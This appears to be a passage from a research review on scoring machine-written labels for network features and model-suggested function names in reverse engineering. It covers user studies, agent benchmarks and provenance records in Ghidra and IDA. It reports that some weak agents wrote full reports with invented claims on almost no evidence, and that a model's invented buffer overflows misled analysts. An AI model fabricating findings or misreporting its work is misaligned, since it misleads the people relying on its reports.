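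The other method asks only whether the component will activate. The judge reads the label and picks out the inputs that fit it, and the researchers compare these with the inputs that really activated the component. Precision, recall and F1 now count inputs instead of word parts:

- Precision is the share of the inputs picked out by the judge that activate the component.
- Recall is the share of the inputs that activate the component that the judge picked out.

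Someone who sees a feature activate and looks up its label needs the label to have high recall, because otherwise it will often not fit the input that activated the feature. Using the label to predict when the feature will activate requires high precision as well.

### A feature that activates on 1% of inputs

Precision depends heavily on how researchers choose test inputs. Suppose a feature activates on 1% of all inputs, and a judge given the label picks out 90% of those and wrongly picks out 5% of the rest.

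In a balanced test with 100 inputs that activate the feature and 100 that don't, the judge picks out 90 of the first group and 5 of the second. Precision is 90 / 95, or about 95%. In a sample of 10,000 natural inputs, 100 activate the feature and 9,900 don't. At the same rates, the judge picks out 90 inputs correctly and 495 wrongly, so precision is 90 / 585, or about 15%.

| Measure | Balanced test | Natural data |
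|---|---|---|
| Activating inputs picked out | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other inputs picked out | 5 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

Both columns use the same label and judge. For precision to reach 90% on natural data, the share of non-activating inputs that the judge selects by mistake would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Reporting the share of correct decisions would not solve the problem. The judge is right about 95% of the natural inputs, but a judge who ignored the label and always answered "no" would be right about 99%.

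Balanced tests are still common, because researchers would otherwise have to judge thousands of inputs to find a few that activate the feature. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used a very small balanced test to check labels for features in Pythia, a family of open language models. A language model wrote each label from ten texts that strongly activated the feature. It then judged whether the label fit each of ten new texts, five that activated the feature and five that did not. The researchers kept the label if F1 exceeded 0.9.

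With only ten texts, the only passing scores are 1.00, when every decision is correct, and 0.91, when one text is wrongly accepted. Missing a single text lowers the score to 0.89, which fails. Every label in Sawmya and colleagues' main table has one of the two passing scores, such as "Natural Phenomena and Processes" with 0.91 and "Newton's Laws Applications" with 1.00.

A score of 0.91 therefore means that the label wrongly fitted one of the five non-activating texts. The autoencoder allows only one active feature per text, and 211 features were active at some point during training, so the average feature activates on about one text in 200. If a label fitted 20% of the texts that don't activate its feature, its precision on natural data would be around 2%.

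Five texts are too few to tell whether the rate is that high, because a label that wrongly fits 20% of the other texts would still pass all five checks about a third of the time.

### Using a crowd to score labels over the whole dataset

Many human evaluations use an even narrower range of inputs than a balanced test. Researchers show people the images that most activate a neuron and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only a kind of recall for the strongest activations. The label "animal" would score well for a neuron that responds only to dogs, because nobody checks whether cats and horses activate it.

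*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Beyond Top Activations*) used human ratings to estimate the correlation over a whole dataset. Crowdworkers saw a label and 15 images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept. Having three people rate every image in ImageNet's validation set would have cost about $600 per label, so the researchers looked for a way to use far fewer ratings.

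Choosing images at random doesn't work well, because most concepts are rare. A random sample of 90 images may contain no lizards at all, and then it reveals nothing about the label "lizard". The researchers instead used importance sampling, which selects informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards:

1. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, gives a cheap estimate of whether the concept is present in each image.
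2. The researchers convert the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate into standard deviations above or below their averages, and multiply the two.
3. They draw images with a probability proportional to the size of this product, plus a small constant so that every image has some chance.
4. They give each selected image a weight that cancels its advantage. An image that was ten times as likely to appear as under random sampling counts one tenth as much.

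This reached about the same accuracy as random sampling with a thirtieth of the images.

The raters also made mistakes. On concepts with known answers, crowdworkers were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images and one rater checks each image, raters would correctly mark about 87 images as containing the concept and wrongly mark about 1,287 others. The ratings used as the correct answers therefore have the same base-rate problem.

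The researchers therefore combined the ratings with Bayes' rule, which takes into account how likely the concept was before anyone looked. Suppose that two people both say an image contains a lizard. If only 1% of images do, the probability that they are right is

0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.31

A majority vote would have treated this image as certainly showing a lizard. If SigLIP had initially estimated a 50% probability that it showed one, the same two votes would raise that probability to about 98%. Using SigLIP's estimate as the starting point reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

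With 90 images and two raters per image, scoring one label cost $0.72. In a trial, the estimated correlation differed from the true one by about 12% on average, or 16% when the starting probability was the same for every image. The researchers tested only five neurons, chosen for their clear concepts, so errors may be larger for labels that are harder to judge.

### How the labelling methods ranked

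Oikarinen and colleagues then compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They had used an automatic version of the test to choose these five from a larger group. In that version, MILAN scored lower than MAIA on both networks.

| Method | How it produces a label | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
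| Linear Explanations | Picks the concept from a fixed list that best tracks activations over the whole range | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations with a list of concepts, using CLIP | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | Experiments with an agent | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Picks the best-fitting class or group of classes from the dataset | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has language models describe strongly activating images | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

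The figures for each network use SigLIP's starting probabilities, and the overall average also includes the results without them. The last three methods' scores are too close to rank them.

MAIA came last on ResNet-50, even though it was the only method that runs experiments. Its own evaluation, described earlier, measured whether a label could be used to produce images that strongly activated the neuron. A very specific label can do well on that test without describing the many images that activate the neuron moderately. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is one reason methods based on language models did poorly. The other reason they suggest is that these methods were inconsistent, producing some excellent descriptions and some poor ones.

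The winning version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its labels, and the researchers also used SigLIP to choose the methods, the images and the starting probabilities, which is a reason to be cautious about its win. Reassuringly, it also came first when every image had the same starting probability, although its lead on the vision transformer was then small compared with the uncertainty. The order of the other methods did change, with Describe-and-Dissect moving from third to second on ResNet-50.

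All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Rater errors explain part of this, but a single phrase is also often not enough to describe a neuron. In the automatic test on ResNet-50, a version of Linear Explanations that used the dataset's own class labels scored 0.18 with one concept per neuron and 0.29 with an average of about four. The longer descriptions take more effort to read and check.

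The results come from late layers of two networks, and crowdworkers may favour simple labels over ones that need expert knowledge. The researchers think methods based on language models might do better on features from a sparse autoencoder, because the strongest activations of those features may be more representative of the rest.

They also recorded that labelling 100 neurons with MAIA, using GPT-4o in place of the original GPT-4V, cost about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for the vision transformer. These totals include second runs for about 10 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 transformer neurons that MAIA had failed to describe the first time. At $0.65 to $1.16 per neuron, writing a label with MAIA cost roughly as much as having people score it. The smaller open models the researchers tried at the time often failed to write code that ran, so they were not a cheaper alternative.

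### Scoring vision features with captions

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the sparse-autoencoder features that Oikarinen and colleagues left out. The hypothesis in the title holds that networks represent human-understandable concepts as directions in their internal activity. The researchers adapted OpenAI's test of predicted activations to images as follows:

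1. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model described each square.
2. For each feature, a language model read the captions from five strongly activating images, together with the feature's activation on every square, and wrote a label.
3. The language model then read the label and the captions for ten other images, five of which strongly activated the feature and five of which were random. It predicted the activation on each of the 160 squares.
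4. The score was the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

One feature's label described green vegetation, especially the texture and shape of leaves and grass. Activations predicted from the label had a correlation of 0.76 with the real ones, but they were often too high, such as 9 for a square of grass where the real activation was 5. Correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the real activations, so a good score doesn't mean that a reader could predict the actual strength.

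Most features did worse. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image collection, with up to 200 features tested in each, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one combination, the score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the method does use the content of the images.

A good label can still score low if the captioning model left out the relevant detail or the language model made poor predictions from the label. Changing only the language model raised the average score for the same autoencoder from 0.20 to 0.35. Half of the test images were chosen from those that activated the feature most, so these scores, like those from balanced tests, do not show how well a label would work on natural data.

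The researchers ran a small user study to see whether people would give similar scores. For each of two features, participants looked at five images, wrote down what they thought the feature responded to, and predicted its activation on ten more images. Of 21 participants, the researchers kept the 16 whose descriptions were specific enough.

| Feature | Language model's score | Participants' average score |
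|---|---|---|
| Tree branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The language model also tended to do well on the same images as the participants. Over 14 images, the correlation between their scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relation could be anywhere from weak to very strong. Six more images did not activate the feature, so no correlation was possible for them. The language model correctly predicted no activity for four of these.

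This is weak evidence for replacing human judgement with the automatic score. Both features had an obvious meaning, and removing participants with vague descriptions probably improved the human scores. The study can't show whether people and the language model would agree about features that are hard to describe, where an independent check would be most useful.

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their score with other measures of feature interpretability, including the monosemanticity score, which uses no label and measures how similar a feature's activating images are to each other. The two scores did not correlate strongly and could lead to opposite conclusions. In the final layer of the vision network DINO, the autoencoder's features scored higher than the original neurons for predicted activations (0.35 against 0.28) but lower for monosemanticity (0.050 against 0.060).

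### Why name scores and label scores are not comparable

SymGen's F1 of 0.351 for function names is not directly comparable to the 0.91 that some Pythia labels received, because SymGen's score is based on matching word parts and the Pythia score is based on correct decisions about texts.

The scores also have different baselines. On a balanced test, a judge who says that every input fits the label gets an F1 of 0.67 without reading the label. On natural data where 1% of inputs activate the feature, the same judge gets 0.02. If the score is a correlation, a judge who ignores the label can expect about zero. A system that names functions has no comparable shortcut, because no single guess shares many word parts with most function names.

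Comparing a model's names with the author's tends to understate the model's accuracy, because a correct name worded differently from the author's can score zero. A balanced test includes too few of the inputs on which a label could fail, so it tends to overstate the label's accuracy.

A direct comparison would need to test function names and component labels on the same task. For example, researchers could show people only a function's name or a component's label and ask them to predict what it will do with a new input. The inputs would also have to be equally typical of what the program and the network normally receive, since unusual inputs could make either annotation seem more or less accurate.

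## Whether analysts understand more when a model writes the names

Accuracy scores measure how well a machine-written name fits the code or matches the programmer's own name, not whether the name helps an analyst understand the program better. To find out whether it does, researchers have to give people programs to analyse, with and without a model's help, and check what they learned.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) compared how 48 people worked with and without a model's help. Novices worked much faster with it, but experts showed no clear gain. Participants who wrote more annotations themselves tended to understand more, but the number of annotations the model wrote had no clear relation to understanding.

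### A survey and an experiment with 48 analysts

The researchers first surveyed 153 people who had used language models in reverse engineering. About a third used them often or always, and about two thirds found them useful only sometimes. The most common use was summarising functions (64% of respondents), followed by identifying known algorithms (29%), renaming variables (28%) and renaming functions (23%). Fewer people asked models to find vulnerabilities (17%) or explain library functions (2%).

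Basque and colleagues built all six uses and a chat window into DAILA, an IDA plugin that works on one function at a time. GPT-4o was the default model, and participants could choose others of its generation, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Of the 48 participants, 24 called themselves experts and had an average of six years' experience, and 24 called themselves novices and had an average of two. Each person analysed two programs and had the model for one of them, chosen at random. They could not use a debugger or run the programs, so both the people and the models had to rely on reading the code.

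Each program had 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code. Participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could obtain a secret text called the flag.

- **RPC** is a server whose messages use Base64, a simple form of compression, and an encryption method called TEA. Only the administrator can load the flag. The administrator's name is in the code, and an attacker can guess the key that protects the password because the program derives it from the time.
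- **Secrets** stores encrypted files for several users. A flaw in its `show` command lets any user read a hash of the administrator's key, which is a value computed from the key that can confirm a correct guess. The key depends on only two bytes, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Two researchers scored each report independently. A report earned one point for each of seven facts, such as the flaw in `show`, and an eighth for a fully correct solution. The two scorers agreed on 753 of 768 points. A person's "understanding rate" was their score divided by the minutes they spent.

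The participants worked for a total of 109 hours and sent the model 1,517 queries, 728 from experts and 789 from novices.

### Faster novices and little change for experts

Novices' average understanding rate rose from 0.04 points a minute without the model to 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% based on the unrounded rates. The p-value was 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the model had no effect. Experts' average rate rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

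The understanding rate favors people who stop early. Someone who earns two of the eight points in ten minutes gets 0.20 points a minute, while someone who earns all eight in 80 minutes gets 0.10. Participants chose when to stop, so the novices' gain could reflect higher scores, shorter sessions or both.

The scoring also favoured naming standard algorithms, which models do well. Three of the seven facts for RPC and two of the seven for Secrets were algorithm names, so a novice could earn a point by copying "Base64" from the model's summary without understanding the function. Still, recognising an algorithm quickly is useful. One novice said that the model identified the Base64 and TEA functions "almost instantly", which left more time for the rest of the program.

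A study with 24 experts could easily miss a moderate gain, so the result for experts doesn't rule out that the model helped them. The statistical test also treated each person's two sessions as if they came from different people, which usually makes a real change harder to detect. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and novices who had the model, but the two groups may still have performed differently.

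The difference between the programs may also have introduced error. Both groups scored more than a point higher on RPC than on Secrets, although the programs did not differ significantly in the sessions without the model. Random assignment should balance such differences on average, but it may not do so fully in groups of 24. According to the paper's text, 87% of participants found the programs similarly hard, but its table of answers shows 31 of 48, or 65%.

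The model did change how experts spent their time. With it, they spent less than half as long on four functions that implement standard algorithms, including the Base64 decoder, but at least three times as long on two custom functions. Basque and colleagues suggest that the experts may have used the time they saved to study the harder code, but they may instead have needed it to check the model's output.

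EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, compares these results with a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In that trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The experts in the reverse-engineering study did not slow down overall.

Of the 48 participants, 44 agreed that the model let them understand functions faster, and 34 felt more confident in their solutions. But the experts' measured rate changed little, so an analyst's own impression is a poor guide to whether an assistant is helping.

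### Annotations by people and by the model

With the model, the average number of annotations per program rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices, counting names, types and comments by both the person and the model. These are increases of 56% and 63%, somewhat below the "at least 66%" in the paper's abstract.

The researchers checked the function names against the originals and accepted any name with the same meaning. For example, `handle_connection` counted as correct for `handle_request`.

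| Functions | Model's names correct | People's names correct |
|---|---|---|
| 13 that implement known algorithms | 85% | 66% |
| 37 others | 57% | 65% |

Basque and colleagues call the difference for known algorithms significant but report p = 0.4, which would not be significant. This may be a misprint for 0.04. The difference for the other functions was not significant (p = 0.82).

Across all 50 functions, these figures average 64% for the model and 65% for people. But the model's errors were concentrated in the custom functions, where an analyst can't check a name against a published description of the algorithm.

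The study's central finding is that participants who made more annotations by hand tended to have higher understanding scores (p = 0.01), while the number of annotations the model wrote directly had no significant relation to the score (p = 0.34).

This contrast is weaker than it looks, because a real correlation can fail to reach significance in a small study. A study of 48 people would miss a true correlation of 0.3 almost half the time.

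The paper does not report the size of either correlation, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. In a sample of 48, p = 0.34 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative. If it was positive, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.41. That interval includes 0.37, which is roughly the correlation that would give p = 0.01 in a sample of the same size. The model's annotations could therefore have been as closely related to understanding as the ones people wrote.

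Basque and colleagues also looked at what participants did immediately after using the model. Three sequences went with a higher understanding rate:

| Model's action | Person's next action | Correlation with understanding rate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises a function | Renames the function | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Summarises a function | Changes the function's type | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Renames variables | Renames the function | 0.42 | 0.01 |

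A summary followed by a rename was by far the most common of these, occurring 154 times. Variable renaming followed by a function rename occurred only 19 times. In the Base64 example, the model might summarise `sub_401A30` as a decoder, and the analyst would then rename it `base64_decode`. The researchers found no similar relation when a person made an annotation first and then asked the model.

### Three invented buffer overflows

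Participants made mistakes in their reports about equally often with and without the model. Of the 96 reports, 20 contained at least one misunderstanding, 10 from each condition. EURECOM's summary does not match this even split, because it attributes false leads in about 20% of sessions to the model's suggestions.

The kinds of mistake did differ. Three reports described a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input overwrite neighbouring memory, where none existed. All three came from people who had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in the RPC server. The model had suggested the overflow in a different function to each person, and each spent more than three times as long as average on that function. Basque and colleagues add in their conference slides that all three submitted an incorrect solution early.

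The slides count these cases as three detected hallucinations in 1,517 responses. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only hallucinations that reached a report. For example, one expert rejected the model's claim that a function used memory after freeing it.

Participants used the vulnerability command only 34 times, so about one use in eleven led to an invented flaw in a report. People who used the command more had lower understanding scores (correlation −0.35, p = 0.01). The command may have misled them, but people who were already stuck may also have been more likely to try it.

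### Whether the act of naming produces understanding

Basque and colleagues suggest that naming is part of understanding. To rename `sub_401A30`, an analyst has to commit to a hypothesis about what the function does, which may prompt a closer look at the code. If a model writes the name, the analyst can skip that step. This would explain why people's own annotations were associated with understanding and why all three successful sequences ended with a person's edit.

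But the same pattern could appear even if naming had no effect. Analysts can name the functions they already understand and may leave placeholders on the rest. People who worked harder would probably also have more names and higher scores. The summaries fit this explanation too, since an analyst is more likely to rename a function after reading a summary that makes sense.

The number of model-written annotations is also a poor measure of how much the model helped. One command renames every variable in a function, so running it on a long function can add many annotations, whether or not the analyst reads them.

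People who were struggling may also have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit. The ten participants with the lowest understanding rates averaged 3.43 queries per function, compared with 1.71 for the ten with the highest.

The same problem affects the study's finding that early queries work best. Nine of the ten participants with the highest rates made all their queries about a function on their first visit to it. Early help may have been more useful, but someone who understands a function quickly also has less reason to return and ask again.

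Random assignment avoids this problem. *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 40 people, 30 of them students. Each participant answered questions about four short decompiled functions from open-source projects. For each function, participants were randomly assigned to see either Hex-Rays' ordinary output or the same code with variable names and types from DIRTY, a machine-learning model built to generate them.

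The questions had definite answers, such as a variable's value after a call with particular arguments. The machine-written names and types made little difference to performance, although participants preferred code that had them. The usual scores, which measure how similar the new names are to the originals, did not predict how much the new names helped.

Because participants were randomly assigned, these results can't be explained by better analysts writing more names. But the participants only read existing names, so the study doesn't test the effect of writing them. DIRTY's names could also be misleading, so more accurate names might have helped more. In one function, for example, DIRTY used `index` for a variable that the programmer had called `klen`.

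To test the hypothesis, an experiment would have to control whether the analyst names a function, while making sure that everyone ends up with the same name. It could assign functions to three conditions at random:

| Condition | While studying the function | Before the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Given name | The analyst sees a correct machine-written name | The name stays |
| Own name | The analyst must type a name before moving on | The correct name replaces it |
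| No name | The analyst sees only a placeholder | The correct name replaces it |

Everyone would have the same time for each function and then predict what it does with new inputs. The possible explanations lead to different results:

- If the act of naming produces understanding, people should do better on functions they had to name than on functions in either of the other conditions.
- If people simply name what they already understand, requiring a name should give no advantage over the placeholder.
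- If having a good name helps, people should do better with the given name than with the placeholder.

The researchers could also include some wrong names, such as `base64_decode` for a function that uses a private encoding. This would show whether people are more likely to notice an error if they first had to choose a name themselves.

Such a study would need to be larger than those so far. If each person worked in only one condition, about 100 people per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The study would need considerably fewer people if each worked in all three conditions, on different functions.

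### Agents that solved the programs without annotating them

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, tested nine models on RPC and Secrets as agents working without a person. Each model used IDA through a version of mrexodia's MCP server with 61 tools. Like the human participants, the agents could not use a debugger or run the programs.

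The prompt described the task but did not suggest a strategy. Each model analysed each program five times and wrote a report, which GPT-5.1 graded on the same seven facts. In a check of 200 individual grades, 94.5% matched the consensus of three human graders.

For comparison, the researchers ranked the 48 human participants by understanding rate on each program. The table gives average scores out of seven.

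| Group or model | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

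On both programs, the researchers could rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored more than one point below the top ten people. This is stronger evidence than finding no significant difference, which may only mean that a study had too little data.

The three agents were also about 7.2 times as fast as the top ten people on RPC and about 4.2 times as fast on Secrets. The agents took an average of 10.5 minutes on RPC and 11.1 on Secrets, while the people took 75.0 and 46.6.

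Some of those people probably had a model's help too. The researchers chose the top ten from all 48 participants, each of whom had used a model on one program, although the paper's discussion of its limitations calls the group unassisted. The programs and their source code were also public before some of the models finished training, so Doria and colleagues cannot rule out that a model had seen them.

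The best agent runs left no annotations in the analysis database because they never used the server's tools for renaming, setting types and commenting. People in the top group often returned to functions they had already seen. On RPC, 86% of a typical person's function views were repeat visits, compared with 8% for the three strong agents. Both groups still looked at more than 90% of the functions in a typical session.

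Doria and colleagues suggest that people store what they learn in the database, while agents may rely on their context. A name reminds a person what a function does when they return to it, but an agent still has the function's code in its prompt. On these small programs, the strongest agents used no more than 6% of their context windows.

The result shows that an agent can understand a small program without naming its functions, but not that agents won't write annotations or that names don't help them. The agent's task was to write a report, and it could choose its own method. When Talos asked its models to name every function, they did.

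Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and compared the length of the code with the models' context windows. The code of 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications was too long even for models that can take in at least a million tokens. An agent analysing one of these programs would have to store its findings outside its context window, and the analysis database would be an obvious place.

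Another experiment gives some idea of how much good names help an agent. The researchers changed the `decompile` tool so that it returned the original source code, with the programmer's names and types. Across all nine models, the average score rose by 0.80 points on RPC and 0.58 on Secrets.

The three strong agents scored about the same as before, but they were already close to the maximum. They read less, and the share of functions they viewed on Secrets fell from 73% to 33%. Source code restores types and structure as well as names, so the names may account for only part of these effects.

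Some weaker agents wrote reports with almost no evidence. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent made at most two useful tool calls but still wrote a full report with invented claims.

Other agents could read the code but had trouble using the tools to find it. Gemma 4 31B's score on RPC rose from 3.2 to 6.8 when the researchers put the whole decompiled program into its prompt and removed the tools.

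A strong agent's report may be enough for an analyst who needs only the flag. But someone who opens the database afterwards will still find functions with placeholder names and will have to match the report to the code. Doria and colleagues scored the agents' understanding and did not measure what people learned from the agents' reports.

The three strong agents are much more capable than the models in the earlier study, so the accuracy figures for names and the result for experts may be out of date. But if the act-of-naming hypothesis is correct, more accurate names will solve only part of the problem, because analysts will still miss the benefit of working out the names themselves.

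### People who use network labels

The same question applies to machine-written labels for network components, but neither of the human evaluations described earlier compared people who had such labels with people who had none. Oikarinen and colleagues had people judge finished labels, and Chiaburu and colleagues had people describe features themselves and then predict activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues' design could test the act-of-naming hypothesis if it included a group that received an accurate label instead of writing one. If the people who wrote their own descriptions made better predictions than this group, that would support the hypothesis for networks too. In an experiment closer to Basque and colleagues', people would explain a network's mistakes with and without a catalogue of labels.

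Even if writing labels helps people understand a network, they could label only a small part of it, because a sparse autoencoder can have so many features.

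## Recording who wrote an annotation and on what evidence

When a model renames `sub_401A30` to `base64_decode`, the new name looks the same as one an analyst chose after an hour's work. The next reader, whether a colleague or a model in a later session, has little reason to open the function again and is likely to treat the name as established fact when interpreting other functions.

### How a wrong name affects the names above it

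As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model names a program's functions from the bottom up. It starts with leaf functions, which call no other functions in the program, and names 85% of them correctly. It then names the functions that call them. To keep the arithmetic simple, each caller calls only one function. The model names a caller correctly 80% of the time if the called function's name is right, but only 40% of the time if that name is wrong.

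The model's accuracy for the first level of callers is

0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.74

and for the level above it is

0.74 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.40 ≈ 0.70

If accuracy at one level is p, accuracy at the next is 0.4 + 0.4p. Accuracy settles where the two are equal, at p = 2/3, or about 67%. If every name below had been correct, accuracy would have stayed at 80%.

The errors also tend to occur together. The model gets both a leaf function and its caller wrong in 9% of cases (0.15 × 0.60), compared with about 4% (0.15 × 0.26) if the two errors were unrelated. Two names that fit together are therefore weaker evidence for each other than they appear.

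Marking unreviewed names could help if it led the annotator to read the function below before relying on its name. We suppose that this raises the 40% figure to 60%. The mark could also do harm, because an annotator who distrusts good names loses useful information. In the last column, we assume that this lowers the 80% figure to 75%.

| Level | No marks | Marks | Marks, with some needless distrust |
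|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf functions | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Their callers | 74.0% | 77.0% | 72.8% |
| Next level | 69.6% | 75.4% | 70.9% |
| Next level | 67.8% | 75.1% | 70.6% |
| Settles near | 66.7% | 75.0% | 70.6% |

If marks cause needless distrust, they give slightly worse results than no marks for the first callers, but better results for all the functions above them. Under these assumptions, marks matter most in programs with long call chains.

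Real programs are more complicated, because a caller usually calls several functions and a model may correct a function name that doesn't fit with the others. Researchers could measure the real percentages by deliberately giving a function a wrong name and counting how often a model then misnames its callers.

### The source type in Ghidra

Ghidra attaches a source type to each symbol (a named item such as a function or label). Ghidra's *Enum SourceType* lists four, shown here from highest to lowest priority with examples added.

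| Source type | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `USER_DEFINED` | The user | A name that an analyst typed |
| `IMPORTED` | Imported information | `recv`, from the program's list of imports |
| `ANALYSIS` | Automatic analysis | The name of a library function that Ghidra recognised |
| `DEFAULT` | Ghidra's default | The placeholder `FUN_00401a30` |

Ghidra's automatic tools can use this order to decide what they may replace. The change history for version 12.0 lists a fix for an analyser that had wrongly replaced functions with the same priority (Ghidra, 2025).

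If a model's guess has the source type `USER_DEFINED` and the analyst later imports a file of the programmer's own names, those names would get the type `IMPORTED`. That type ranks below `USER_DEFINED`, so a tool that follows the ranking would keep the guess. A model-written name should therefore rank below an imported one.

The change histories for versions 12.0 and 12.1 announce no source type for AI-written annotations. Ghidra (2026) dates version 12.1 to May 2026. Ghidra also leaves `SourceType` out of its list of types that changed between versions 11.4.3 and 12.0. But an earlier version may have added a value, and the reference page with the four source types doesn't name the version it describes. An analyst can check an installed copy with a short script built around this loop:

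```java
for (SourceType c : SourceType.values())
    println(c.getDisplayString());
```

Version 12.0 did make it safer to have more than four values. Its developers changed various checks that compared a source type with particular values so that they compare priorities instead. For example, a check for `ANALYSIS` or `DEFAULT` would miss a new value ranked between them, but a check for anything below `IMPORTED` would include it.

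Even a dedicated value helps only if the assistant uses it. Ghidra's function for creating a label takes the source type as an argument, so the developer of an MCP server has to choose one. The README for 13bm's *GhidraMCP* lists tools for renaming functions and adding comments, but doesn't specify which source type they set or describe any automatic mark on the comments.

An analyst can find out which source type the server records by letting it rename one function in a copy of the database. Since version 11.4, Ghidra has shown a label's source type when the analyst hovers over it in the Listing, the window with the disassembled code. If the source is the user, the field doesn't distinguish the model's names from the analyst's own. If the source is analysis, the model's guesses are mixed with the results of Ghidra's ordinary analysers, which may be much more reliable.

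Comments need a separate record of who wrote them. Ghidra keeps a history of changes to a comment, with a user name and a date. But a plugin runs inside the analyst's copy of Ghidra, so a model's comment would normally appear under the analyst's name.

### Automatic and user-given names in IDA

IDA also distinguishes names by origin. Its scripting interface has separate checks for placeholders such as `sub_401A30`, for other names that IDA generated, such as `aHello` for the text string "Hello", and for names that a user gave.

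A script can mark a new name in IDA as automatic. If it doesn't, IDA normally treats the name as the user's, even if a model supplied it. The automatic label still wouldn't show that the name came from a model, because IDA's own analysis also produces automatic names.

This is why conventions such as the `VIBE_` prefix in Talos's trial are useful. The prefix needs no support from IDA and appears wherever the function's name does. However, it depends on the model following an instruction to add it. A log of tool calls, such as the history panel in angr management, doesn't have that weakness because the software writes it.

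### What label catalogues store

Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the features of language models, stores more about the origin of a label than IDA or Ghidra does about the origin of a name. It lists a machine-written label with the model that wrote it and a short code for the method, which indicates what evidence the model received. It can also store scores for a label, but many labels have none.

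Research papers often state once, for a whole set of labels, who wrote them and how. MILAN's catalogue contains descriptions written by people, and its paper explains how they wrote them. This works while the labels stay with the paper. If somebody copies the label "grass" into another catalogue, a reader there can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

The agent in the AnyBottle study had to produce a better record, including whether experiments had confirmed each label. If the agent reported its work accurately, a reader could see from the record that a label such as "gas-station fuel nozzle" needed checking.

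A score should also come with the number of test inputs and how they were selected. Some Pythia labels received an F1 of 0.91 on a test of ten texts, and that score would look far more reliable in a catalogue that left out the test.

### Author, method, evidence and review

Marking a name as machine-written identifies its author, but readers also need to know how the author chose the name, what evidence supports it and whether anyone has checked it.

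The useful details about an annotation's author are the model's version, the tool it used and the person who started the session. If a model turns out to make a particular mistake, an analyst can use these details to find the other names it assigned. Authorship alone is a poor guide to accuracy, since the model in Basque and colleagues' study did better than people on known algorithms but not on other functions.

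**Method.** This records whether the annotator read or tested, which a later reader can't recover from the name.

Two annotators may both have read the function, but only one may have looked at the table of values. An annotation should therefore give evidence specific enough for someone to repeat the check, such as "table entry for `Z` is 25" rather than "high confidence".

A person may have checked, changed or rejected the name, or no one may have looked at it. Review is separate from testing, because a reviewer may approve a name without running anything and a tested label may still be unreviewed.

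### A minimal record

The table below fills in one record for the Base64 function and another for the grass neuron. Both follow the invented sessions described earlier.

| Field | Base64 function | Grass neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Function at address 401A30, with a fingerprint of the program file | Layer and index, with the exact version of the network |
| Annotation | `base64_decode` | "Grass surrounding animals" |
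| Previous value | `sub_401A30` | None |
| Author | Model and version, through IDA Pro MCP; analyst who started the session; date | MAIA with GPT-4V; researcher who started the session; date |
| Method | Read the code and looked at the table; did not run the function | Tested generated and edited images |
| Evidence | Collects six bits at a time; stops at the equals sign; table entry for `Z` is 25; other entries not compared | Activation 7.2 for sheep in a meadow, 6.8 for horses, 1.1 for a tractor, 0.8 for an empty meadow and 0.9 for sheep on a beach; one picture each |
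| Review | None | None |

The next reader can tell from the evidence field what still needs checking. The analyst should compare all 64 entries with the standard ones, because a private encoding could keep the standard value for `Z` and shuffle the others. The neuron's record lists only one picture per condition and no test of how the neuron affects the network's answer.

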